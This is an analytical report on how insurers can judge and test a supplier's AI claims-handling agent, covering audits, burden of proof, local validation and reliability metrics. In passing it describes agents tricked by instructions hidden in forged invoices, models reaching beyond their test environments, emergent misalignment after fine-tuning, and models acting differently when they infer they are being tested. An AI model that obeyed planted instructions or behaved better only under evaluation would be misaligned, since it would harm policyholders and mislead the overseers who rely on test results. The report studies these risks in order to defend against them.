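Payment seems easier to solve than the other problems. An insurers' trade association could commission one test of the integrator's agent and divide the bill among its members. Each insurer would pay little, and the tester would be working for the buyers. The association would still need the integrator's cooperation, and might care less than householders do about wrongful refusals.

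How much access a tester needs depends on the question. Checking how the integrator handles updates requires seeing internal records. A tester can measure how often the agent refuses valid claims with only a test copy of the agent and the insurer's old claims, and the insurer can arrange access to both through its contract.

The weakness of the methods is harder to overcome. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier review that found about two-thirds of responsible AI tools came with no evidence that they were usable or effective. Supporters of outside testing can fairly reply that suppliers and customers use the same methods. But people tend to trust a certificate more than a supplier's own figures, so an independent tester's mistake may mislead more buyers.

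### The auditors that six American companies agreed to hire

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on AI safety, on 29 September 2026. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its most advanced models during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

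The controls cover the models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. Companies should also prevent their models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month. The auditor's job is "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no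 deadline for finishing. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The insurer may not see the results. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and as Mascellino and Stan describe them, neither the four layers nor the December deadlines require the company to publish the findings or share them with customers. A company could choose to release a summary, but the audit would mostly concern severe risks from the model, and the insurer would learn nothing about how often the integrator's agent refuses a valid claim for a burst pipe. The summary might show whether the developer's controls stop a model from entering systems it shouldn't, which is worth asking about before connecting an agent to the payment system.

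## The view that the supplier should keep the burden of proof

Critics of these aids think they can leave customers doing the supplier's job. Suppose the integrator doesn't know whether a forged invoice can trick its claims agent into paying. It could spend three months finding out, or it could send the insurer a checklist with the line "Customer has confirmed that the agent resists manipulated documents". A manager with a launch date to meet ticks the box and signs, although nobody has tested the agent with forged invoices. If the agent later pays a criminal, the integrator can produce the insurer's signed confirmation, whether or not a court would accept it.

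Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, complains that AI vendors sell a licence and leave the customer with the staff training, the redesign of its work and the risk. Sweeney, a consultant to small and mid-sized companies, wants part of vendors' pay to depend on agreed results. That is one adviser's opinion, but security agencies have said much the same about software in general. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners abroad, criticises software makers for leaving customers to install security patches at their own expense. The agencies want makers to switch on the most important protections by default and include them in the price, like seat belts in a new car. They apply the same principles to AI models.

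On this view, a product is unproven until its supplier shows otherwise. The arguments for it concern what suppliers know, what they can fix and how much testing costs.

### What the supplier knows and can repair

A developer has watched its model fail in thousands of tests, while the insurer may have seen only a demonstration. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain that users often don't learn about risks because companies keep them confidential or haven't noticed them. Some risks appear only when several companies' parts work together, so no supplier could find them by testing only its own part. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, funded the research.

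The supplier can also act on what it finds. If a test shows that a model obeys instructions hidden in invoices, its developer can train it further and fix the problem for everyone. The insurer can only reject the agent or build a workaround, and every other customer would have to build its own.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The argument about cost comes from Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar whose book *The Costs of Accidents* appeared in 1970. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book in fifty years on the theory of torts, the law of compensation for accidents and other wrongs.

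Courts traditionally asked who had been careless. Calabresi thought it often better to ask who could have avoided the accident most cheaply, and to make that party pay even if it had done nothing wrong. It would then have a reason to take any precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, list three kinds of cost that he wanted the law to keep low:

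- the harm from accidents, plus the cost of preventing them
- the cost of spreading losses, since a loss that would ruin one household may hardly matter when thousands share it
- the cost of running the system, such as lawyers and courts

Disputes over cash machine withdrawals show why the burden of proof can matter. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain the customer often had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in the two countries used similar technology, but Britain had higher fraud losses per person. Two countries are a small sample, but the difference fits Calabresi's reasoning, because American banks had more to gain from securing their machines.

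Suppose 10,000 customers use the same AI model, and each spends $5,000 checking whether it obeys hidden instructions. Together they spend $50 million. If the developer runs the check once for $500,000 and passes on the whole cost, each customer pays $50. This check would probably be better too, since $500,000 buys months of specialists' time, while $5,000 buys perhaps a week of one person's time. The developer could spend $5 million on a much deeper check, and customers would still save 90%.

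The saving depends on the number of customers, and at these prices separate checks are cheaper if there are fewer than 100 customers. An integrator with 500 customers would still save them four-fifths of the cost. Customers also have to believe the result, so the developer would need to show its method and its failures, and perhaps let an outsider repeat part of the work.

### Checks that stay with the customer

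By the same reasoning, the customer should do some of the checks, generally those whose results would differ from one buyer to another.

| Check | Same answer for every customer? | Who can do it most cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model obey instructions hidden in documents? | Mostly | The developer |
| Do the agent's instructions and tools weaken the model's defences? | Yes, for buyers of the same version | The integrator |
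| Does the agent understand how local people describe a leak? | Only within a region | Insurers in that region, perhaps together |
| Does it give people who were in hospital extra time to claim? | No, policies differ | The insurer |
| Do claims handlers overturn wrongful refusals? | No, it depends on the staff and their workload | The insurer |

The first row includes the word "mostly" because the integrator's changes can make a model less safe. Goh and colleagues cite earlier research in which further training on harmless, ordinary data weakened a model's safety behaviour. Connecting a model to a store of documents or making small changes to its standing instructions can also make it less safe. The integrator may do all three, so it would have to repeat some of the developer's checks on the finished agent.

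Calabresi's idea is easiest to apply when one party's precautions make the other's unnecessary. If the developer has tested thoroughly for hidden instructions, the insurer gains little by running the same test. But the developer cannot show whether the insurer's handlers read refusals carefully.

The division also shifts as AI systems do more on their own. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic studies tend to find that developers can avoid harm at the lowest cost, and that operators can do less as a system becomes more autonomous or as the gap in knowledge widens. The paper is about disasters, but the point about autonomy also applies to small claims. A handler who approves each decision has a chance to stop every error, but loses most of those chances once the agent pays or refuses claims by itself.

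### A model in which weak rules backfire

Putting duties on the wrong company might also reduce safety overall. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how. In their game, a "generalist" company develops a general-purpose model and a "specialist" company adapts it for one field, as the integrator does for insurance. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either company or both.

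The game runs in this order:

1. The regulator announces the floors.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how safe to make the model.
4. The specialist decides how much safety to add.
5. The product goes on sale, and the companies share the revenue.

Either company can withdraw instead of investing, in which case both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number, and revenue equals the product's final safety. The developer pays *g*² to raise safety from zero to *g*, and the specialist then pays (*s* − *g*)² to raise it from *g* to *s*. If they split the revenue equally, the developer's profit is *s*/2 − *g*² and the specialist's is *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)². Without any rule, each company adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue.

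| Rule | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The floor of 0.49 lowers final safety from 0.50 to 0.49, because the developer now knows that the specialist must reach the floor whatever the developer does. The developer can therefore stop spending on safety and still collect its half of the revenue, while the specialist does all the safety work and barely makes a profit. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies renegotiate the split under this rule, the developer took about 88% of the revenue, the specialist made no profit, and final safety was again 0.49.

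Safety can fall by more than the small drop from 0.50 to 0.49. With an equal split, the developer makes 0.1875 if it invests as before and half the floor if it does nothing, so it prefers to do nothing once the floor passes 0.375. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, by up to a quarter.

Setting floors for both companies doubles safety and raises both companies' profits. A promise alone wouldn't achieve this. If the developer invested 0.5 first, the specialist would make more money by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to 1, and the developer would end up worse off than with no rule. Enforcing both floors lets each company rely on the other to meet its floor.

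### What the result depends on

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor will backfire in every game of this simple kind, as long as the two companies share the revenue. They also found the effect in simulations where companies choose both safety and performance. But the proof needs several assumptions:

- Buyers pay more for a safer product.
- Costs rise faster and faster as a company adds safety.
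- The specialist can make up for any safety work the developer skips.
- The specialist obeys the rule or leaves the market.
- The floor is below the level that the companies would have reached anyway. A higher floor can't backfire, because the product has to meet it.

The third and fourth assumptions fit a customer checklist badly. An insurer can't retrain a model that acts on forged invoices, and it can tick a box without making anything safer. If it does, the developer may do less and nobody will make up for it, which is worse than any outcome in the table. But a checklist that the insurer enforces by refusing to buy could push the integrator to do more.

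The backfire doesn't occur in a newer model from Tsoy (2026), *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, in which one developer serves several competing companies. The developer chooses its spending on safety before it negotiates its fees, so safer AI lets it charge more. In this model, a weak rule for the downstream companies has no effect, but a stricter one raises safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simple cost formula and their omission of competition and the details of bargaining.

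Tsoy still finds that the developer may spend too little on safety. The developer's safety work benefits every customer, but the developer bargains with each one separately and captures only part of the benefit. The customers would gain by paying together for more safety, but separate bargaining doesn't lead them to do so. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as bad advice rather than catastrophes, so it is the closer match for the insurer.

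Neither paper has data from real companies. Their results differ on whether weak downstream duties make things worse, so the backfire is a reason for caution more than a prediction. But in both models, a developer left to itself can do less safety work than would benefit the companies as a group, which supports the critics' main point.

### A warning from people who build test kits

Some promoters of customer testing share the worry. Goh and colleagues warn that tests like GovTech's "may inadvertently shift the burden of evaluation away from frontier model developers".

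The warning is credible because it counts against their own work. But they don't report any developer cutting back its tests, or say how to prevent it. An agency that runs 1,600 prompts through its chatbot learns how that chatbot responds, but can't tell whether the developer did less work because agencies now run such tests.

### Replies from the suppliers' side

A supplier can fairly say that it doesn't know every use of its product. Reed and colleagues accept that developers design general-purpose agents without the needs of each industry in mind. An integrator that sells only claims agents has less of an excuse for not knowing its customers' needs, but it can't predict that one insurer will connect its agent to an out-of-date set of policies.

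Strict duties could also make suppliers too cautious. If a developer had to prove that its model was safe for every insurance decision, its easiest response might be to forbid insurance work in its terms of use. A careful insurer with good handlers would lose a useful tool, and a less careful one might turn to a supplier with looser terms. In Tsoy's model, overly strict rules can drive the developer out of the market or lead its customers to give up the AI. This is a good reason not to make suppliers prove everything, but a weak reason to exempt them from proving the general claims they use to sell the product.

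Customers also control much of what happens after the sale. The insurer sets payment limits, keeps the policy wordings up to date and decides how many refusals a handler must read in an hour. Even Sweeney advises buyers to keep control of permissions, oversight and audit trails. Reed and colleagues would give the main responsibility to the company that uses the AI, and give suppliers duties in proportion to their contribution, knowledge and control.

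That seems the most sensible arrangement, provided the insurer can get the information it needs. Reed and colleagues doubt that contracts alone will secure this information, because suppliers guard their secrets and buyers don't always know what to ask for. They suggest that regulators could publish a list of what users should obtain, which suppliers wouldn't have to provide but would find harder to refuse.

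### Aids that share work and aids that move it

Software makers often give customers a "hardening guide", a list of steps for making a product secure. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Publishes International Guidance on Implementing Security by Design*, CISA and its partners recommend that makers instead build those steps into the product's default settings and supply a "loosening guide", which explains what customers can change and the risk of each change.

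The integrator could do the same by delivering its agent with human review of every refusal switched on. In its loosening guide, it would warn that switching off the review could leave 396 of the insurer's households a year with a wrongful refusal, based on the cautious figure of 22 wrongful refusals per 1,000 valid claims. The insurer could still switch off the review, but it would know the risk.

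Other features of an aid can also show whether a supplier is sharing the work or moving it:

| Feature | Shares the work | Moves the work |
|---|---|---|
| General tests | The supplier completes them for a named version and shows the failures | The customer confirms that the product is safe |
| Questions for the customer | They concern its own policies, staff and systems | They concern the model's behaviour in general |
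| Missing evidence | "The supplier has not tested this" is a possible answer | The customer must choose yes or no |
| Faults that customers find | The supplier replies by a set date and warns other customers | Each customer finds its own workaround |
| Signatures | Each company signs for what it could check | The customer signs for everything |

The line about manipulated documents would then become two. In the first, the integrator might state that it tried 500 forged invoices on Agent 3.2 and that three triggered a payment. In the second, the insurer would confirm that its payment system blocked all three because the money was going to accounts no policyholder had named.

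## Do a supplier's results hold for the customer's task and the next model version?

If the integrator's figure of three payments from 500 forged invoices would be about the same at every insurer, one test could serve all of its customers, and a fact sheet or certificate would be very useful. But if three invoices get through at one insurer and 60 at another, each insurer needs to test the agent on its own data and in its own working conditions, which is called local validation. The best evidence on how far results carry over comes from hospitals, which have been checking one supplier's figures for years.

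### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released a model in 2018 that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers often judge such a model by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

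In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They compared its scores with clinical signs of sepsis and found an AUROC of only 0.63. With the alert threshold set at 6, the model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives an AUROC range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests, so in at least one of them the model did worse than chance, which is 0.5.

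One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a high score at that point gives the doctor little new information.

Those results are for the original version, and Epic released a second in 2022. The new version uses a different type of model, and a hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Epic's own figures for it, from three sites, were 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as the source of those figures.

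| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that turned out to be sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases without a usable early score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Epic's AUROC figures held up well. Michigan's result was just below Epic's range, and two of the other three systems were above it. But a hospital also has to choose which score triggers an alert, and a threshold that suited one site did not suit another. Emory could catch 60% of cases with a threshold of 37. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share, and about seven of every eight visits flagged at that level were false alarms.

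The last row of the table comes from a limit Epic stated, that its scores aren't reliable in the first hour of a visit unless the patient has had a blood count. This is in effect a condition of use, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can run the test. The same condition excluded almost a third of sepsis cases at Michigan but only a tenth at Emory.

The patients also differed. The model predicted sepsis better in people who were already ill when they arrived. Michigan and Oregon tested it only at large referral hospitals, where cases are more complex. Wong and colleagues conclude that each hospital should check the model locally before relying on it.

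Their study has two weaknesses as a guide to how well results carry over. All four systems had fine-tuned the model before using it, so the study doesn't show how the unadapted version would have performed. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis, and that would make the model look more accurate. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version went live.

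The insurer could see the same pattern even if the integrator's test had no faults. For example, the agent might wrongly refuse 1% of simple claims and 6% of complicated ones, in which one event causes another. If 10% of the integrator's valid test claims were complicated, the overall rate would be 1.5%. An insurer on a stormy coast, where 30% of valid claims were complicated, would get 2.5% from an identical agent. The insurer could calculate its own rate from a fact sheet with separate figures for each type of claim, but not from a single average.

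### Instructions, documents and further training

Epic's model takes in a patient's data and produces a number. A language model also responds to any text the integrator and the insurer give it, so the customer's system can differ in more ways from the one the supplier tested.

Adding one sentence to a prompt can change a model's behaviour in one version and have little effect in another. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, an integrator that finds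 a useful warning sentence for one version would be unwise to assume that it works on another.

Retrieved documents can also make a model less safe. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put harmful questions to 11 models, with and without retrieved documents. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 9.2% with them. Even safe documents could lead a safe model to give unsafe answers. The claims agent would read policy wordings and a claimant's letters in every case, so the developer's figures for questions asked without documents may make it look safer than it is.

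Training a model further on one subject can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. An integrator might train a claims agent on thousands of old refusal letters, test it only on claims, and miss a change in how it handles other subjects.

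Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may be harder to disturb. The percentages are therefore out of date, which is a reason to repeat the measurements on the finished agent.

### One model, two test setups

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games give a more recent measure of how much the harness, the software surrounding a model, affects results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to the ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 62.7% with the standard harness in September. The new version therefore raised the score by about eight points, and changing the harness raised it by about 30 more.

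A buyer can't correct for this by taking 30 points off every score, because the effect of one setting depends on the others. In ARC Prize's September tests with the standard harness, raising the reasoning effort, which users can set, from medium to maximum increased GPT-6 Astra's score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapted harness, it scored between 98% and 100% at every level from medium to maximum.

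Cost was just as hard to predict. With the standard harness, the medium-effort run cost about $48,000 and produced a worse result than the maximum-effort run, which cost about $26,000 because the model needed fewer moves when it reasoned more. An integrator that chose medium effort to save money would have spent almost twice as much.

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises evaluators to copy the real system's tools, filters and memory in their tests, including past interactions that may influence its behaviour. Suppose an AI agent that handles insurance claims keeps notes on each policyholder. A test using only new claimants wouldn't show whether a past dispute makes the agent more likely to refuse a valid claim.

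### Small changes to a question

Results may not carry over even with identical settings, because the customer's cases look slightly different. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four. Those in a group differ in names, layout or the order of details, but are meant to test the same skill at the same difficulty.

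The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on all four attempts. The same five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%.

Some fall is inevitable because one mistake in 16 answers fails the whole group. A model that got each answer right 97% of the time, with its mistakes spread at random, would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher because the mistakes cluster on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

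The clusters are a problem for anyone relying on someone else's test cases. In one group of four questions about spatial reasoning, the models got one question wrong in 78 of 108 attempts (72%) and the other three wrong in 11 of 324 (3%). A supplier that tested only one of the three easy versions would accurately report almost no errors, but a customer whose work resembled the fourth would see the model fail most of the time.

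Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the error rates are higher than they would be for ordinary easy questions. The models also worked without tools or standing instructions. But 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images, often in counting objects or judging positions. An agent that reads photographs of broken windows therefore needs testing on the kind the insurer's customers send, including dark and blurred ones.

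### Guessing what a test is for

A supplier's results could also mislead because a model behaves differently when it treats a situation as a test. OpenAI found worse behaviour in such cases in some of its own safety tests, although the more obvious worry is that the model will behave better.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. In each case, an agent on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models succeeded less often in the tests.

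Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was meant to measure shifted its score substantially, and giving it a false objective shifted the score substantially in the other direction. The gaps between tests and real use were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. Apparently, what a model takes the test to measure matters more than whether it recognizes the test. peralice's result with Fable 5.2 may fit this pattern, since the added line also said what the benchmark measured.

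Tests that make agents look worse than they are can do harm. An insurer comparing two agents could pick the wrong one if the better agent misread the purpose of the test. The insurer can reduce this risk by using real past claims in their original format, with nothing in the prompt or file names to suggest a test. It should also compare the test results with a sample of the agent's decisions in actual use.

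### What an update does to old evidence

Everything so far concerns a single version of a model, and versions can be short-lived. In September 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the new model scored four points higher on the firm's overall index and 12 points higher on a test of command-line work. An insurer that began a three-week test of an agent built on GPT-6 Sol the day the model was released would have finished two weeks after the replacement came out.

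Updates usually improve a model. The second version of Epic's model beat the first at all four health systems and at every alert threshold, so organisations still running the original are probably worse off. Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on the strict measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, up from 49.7% for Fable 5.1.

But a model that is better overall can be worse in one customer's setup. At its highest tested effort, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on the strict measure by 92.4% to 83.4%. When Kelly and colleagues ran both models at low effort, GPT-6 Astra dropped 2.5 points, to about 81%, while GPT-6.2 Astra dropped at least 18, to 74% or less. An integrator that uses low effort to save money could therefore make its agent less consistent by switching to GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of this reversal may be luck, since the scores at the highest effort have margins of error of roughly four to six points, but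 an integrator that saw only the headline scores would have no reason to check for it.

Old evidence is still useful after an update. If the insurer's handlers caught 17 of every 22 wrongful refusals last month, they may well catch a similar share next month, provided the agent's explanations look similar. Results about the agent itself go out of date. They give the insurer reason to expect similar results from the new version, but it should still check, starting with the errors that would do the most harm.

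### Fixed versions, notices and repeat tests

The simplest protection is to fix the version. The integrator names the exact model and instructions, and the insurer keeps using them until it agrees to a change. This gives the insurer time, but only as long as the model developer keeps the old model running. OpenAI gave only about three months' notice before retiring some versions of GPT-4o.

Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, used the newly released Gemini 3.5 Flash when they were writing questions in June and July 2026. Before they ran their final tests, Google retired the model and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they had to leave 3.5 Flash out of their results. A customer might similarly keep sending claims to what it believed was the old model and receive answers from the new one, so an agent's logs should record which model replied.

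An old result can also become wrong even if the model version stays the same. For example, the insurer may load new policy wordings, the integrator may change a filter, or a wet winter may bring a different mix of claims.

The supplier should therefore give notice of changes to any part of the agent, explain what changed and why, and do so early enough for the customer to test the new version. If the insurer needs two weeks to run its tests and handlers need another two to read the failures, ten days' notice is too short. Emergency security repairs can reasonably come with less notice. The insurer could then send all refusals and larger payments to handlers until it has finished testing.

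Third, a supplier can provide a pack of repeat tests, which software engineers call a regression set. It contains the same cases each time, so any difference in the results comes from the agent or from chance. Singapore AISI recommends preparing such sets before release and deciding in advance how often to reassess a system and what should trigger an urgent review.

The pack needs to keep the result of each case as well as the total, because an update can change which cases fail without changing how many. Suppose Agent 3.2 and Agent 3.3 each wrongly refuse 24 of the same 1,600 valid claims, a rate of 1.5%. If only 14 of the refused claims are the same, the new version has fixed ten errors and introduced ten others. If those ten new errors all involve photographs taken at night, the integrator has probably introduced a new fault. If they have nothing in common, the agent may just vary from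 run to run, and running both versions several times would help to show this.

OpenAI uses a similar method on its own models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how the company takes recent conversations from real use, removes identifying details, and has a new model reply in place of the old one. These conversations are more typical of actual use than invented ones and give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

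Outsiders don't have those private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method on public ones. It took about 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, had five of its models write a new final reply to each, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with its best estimates for real use. OpenAI was concerned that people now use AI differently, so older conversations might not bring out the same failures. The insurer's archive could become outdated in the same way, for example if claimants start using AI to write their letters, so the insurer should add new claims to its pack every few months.

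An integrator is well placed to supply the general part of the pack, such as forged invoices and unreadable photographs, along with results for the old and new versions. The insurer should add its own claims and withhold some of them from the integrator. If the integrator sees every case, it may tune the agent to pass them, perhaps without meaning to, and the pack will gradually stop predicting how the agent handles new claims.

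### Comparing suppliers' results with customers'

This evidence shows that results can change between supplier and customer, but not how often they change enough to alter a decision to buy. Researchers tend to pick settings where they expect a difference, and customers who find that their supplier's figures were right have little reason to publish that.

Comparing the integrator's estimate with insurers' own results would settle much of the question. The integrator would first publish its estimate for Agent 3.2, with the settings and the mix of claims. Then 20 insurers would each test the same version on 1,600 of their own valid claims, using the same rules for what counts as a wrongful refusal. Shared rules are important because test results are hard to compare between deployments, a problem Singapore AISI lists as unsolved.

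If the agent's true rate were 1.5% everywhere, most of the insurers' results would fall between about 0.9% and 2.1% by chance. Results in that range would support relying on the integrator's figure and doing only a short local check. If five of the 20 insurers found rates above 4%, the published figure would be a poor guide for a quarter of them. The next step would be to find out whether something those insurers could have known in advance, such as their share of storm claims, explained the difference.

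The four health systems that tested Epic's model came fairly close to this design, but they had Epic's figures from other sites, and each had adapted the model before testing it. For AI agents, an insurers' trade association or Singapore's testing sandbox could organise such a study. The same 20 insurers could then repeat their tests on Agent 3.3 to see whether the integrator's repeat tests had predicted which insurers would get worse results.

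## How much testing one task needs, and what to measure

Before testing an agent on its own insurance claims, the insurer has to decide what counts as a failure and how many claims to use. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a statement about reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, the operating conditions it covers and documented evidence. They count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. The insurer would probably agree for an unusual storm claim, but it should count these handovers separately, because an agent that passed every claim to a handler would never wrongly refuse one and would save no work.

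### Four kinds of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, which they drew from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when someone repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with reworded requests, changed data formats and failing tools.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
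- Safety is how often it breaks set rules, and how much harm results.

They measure these with twelve metrics. Four of the most useful to the insurer work like this:

| Metric | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | For each task, take the share of runs that succeed, *p*, and work out (2*p* − 1)². Then average over all tasks. | Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04 |
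| Prompt robustness | Divide accuracy on reworded requests by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1 | 81% ÷ 90% = 0.9 |
| Calibration | Group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and subtract the average gap from 1 | The agent is 95% sure of 100 claims and gets 80 right, and 60% sure of another 100 and gets 55 right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so it scores 0.90 |
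| Harm severity | For each task with a violation, give the worst one a weight of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). Subtract the average weight from 1. | Eight low, one medium and one high average 0.35, so the score is 0.65 |

An agent that gets a claim wrong in all five runs also scores 1 for outcome consistency, so this metric is only useful alongside accuracy. Consistent mistakes are still easier to manage, because the insurer can identify those claims and send them to handlers. An early version of the formula gave zero to any task without a unanimous result. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, four readers independently spotted this error in the formula.

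Harm severity does not depend on how often violations happen, but Rabanser and colleagues' overall safety score does. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average weight. If the ten violations in the table came from 1,000 tasks, the safety score would be 0.9965, even though one of them did serious harm. The insurer should therefore ask for a description of every serious violation as well as the score.

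### The 15 models, and newer tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings, and GPT-5.5
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

The team tested agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer who might want a refund or a new booking. The team ran each task five times, reworded it in five ways, made tools fail on purpose and asked the agents how confident they were.

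The slight overall gain in reliability came mostly from τ-bench. Reliability barely improved on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most models handled tool failures well, but some were still sensitive to rewording. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a bad sign for an insurer that wants an agent to make payments.

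No model that Rabanser and colleagues tested was close to perfect accuracy, which they accept would also make a model perfectly consistent. This is a reason to measure reliability separately, even in good models. Their study has weaknesses as a guide to any single model. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, ran each benchmark with only one harness, and used an AI model to judge safety.

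Newer models do better on simple questions. In Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and right four times in a row on 97.5% of the questions. It performs almost the same every time on short questions without tools.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on longer office work, using 507 business tasks, 100 of them in car insurance. The model talks to a simulated customer and uses the company's software, and a program then checks whether the right records changed and nothing else did. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 66.5% of single runs, but it succeeded in all 20 runs on only 47.5% of tasks.

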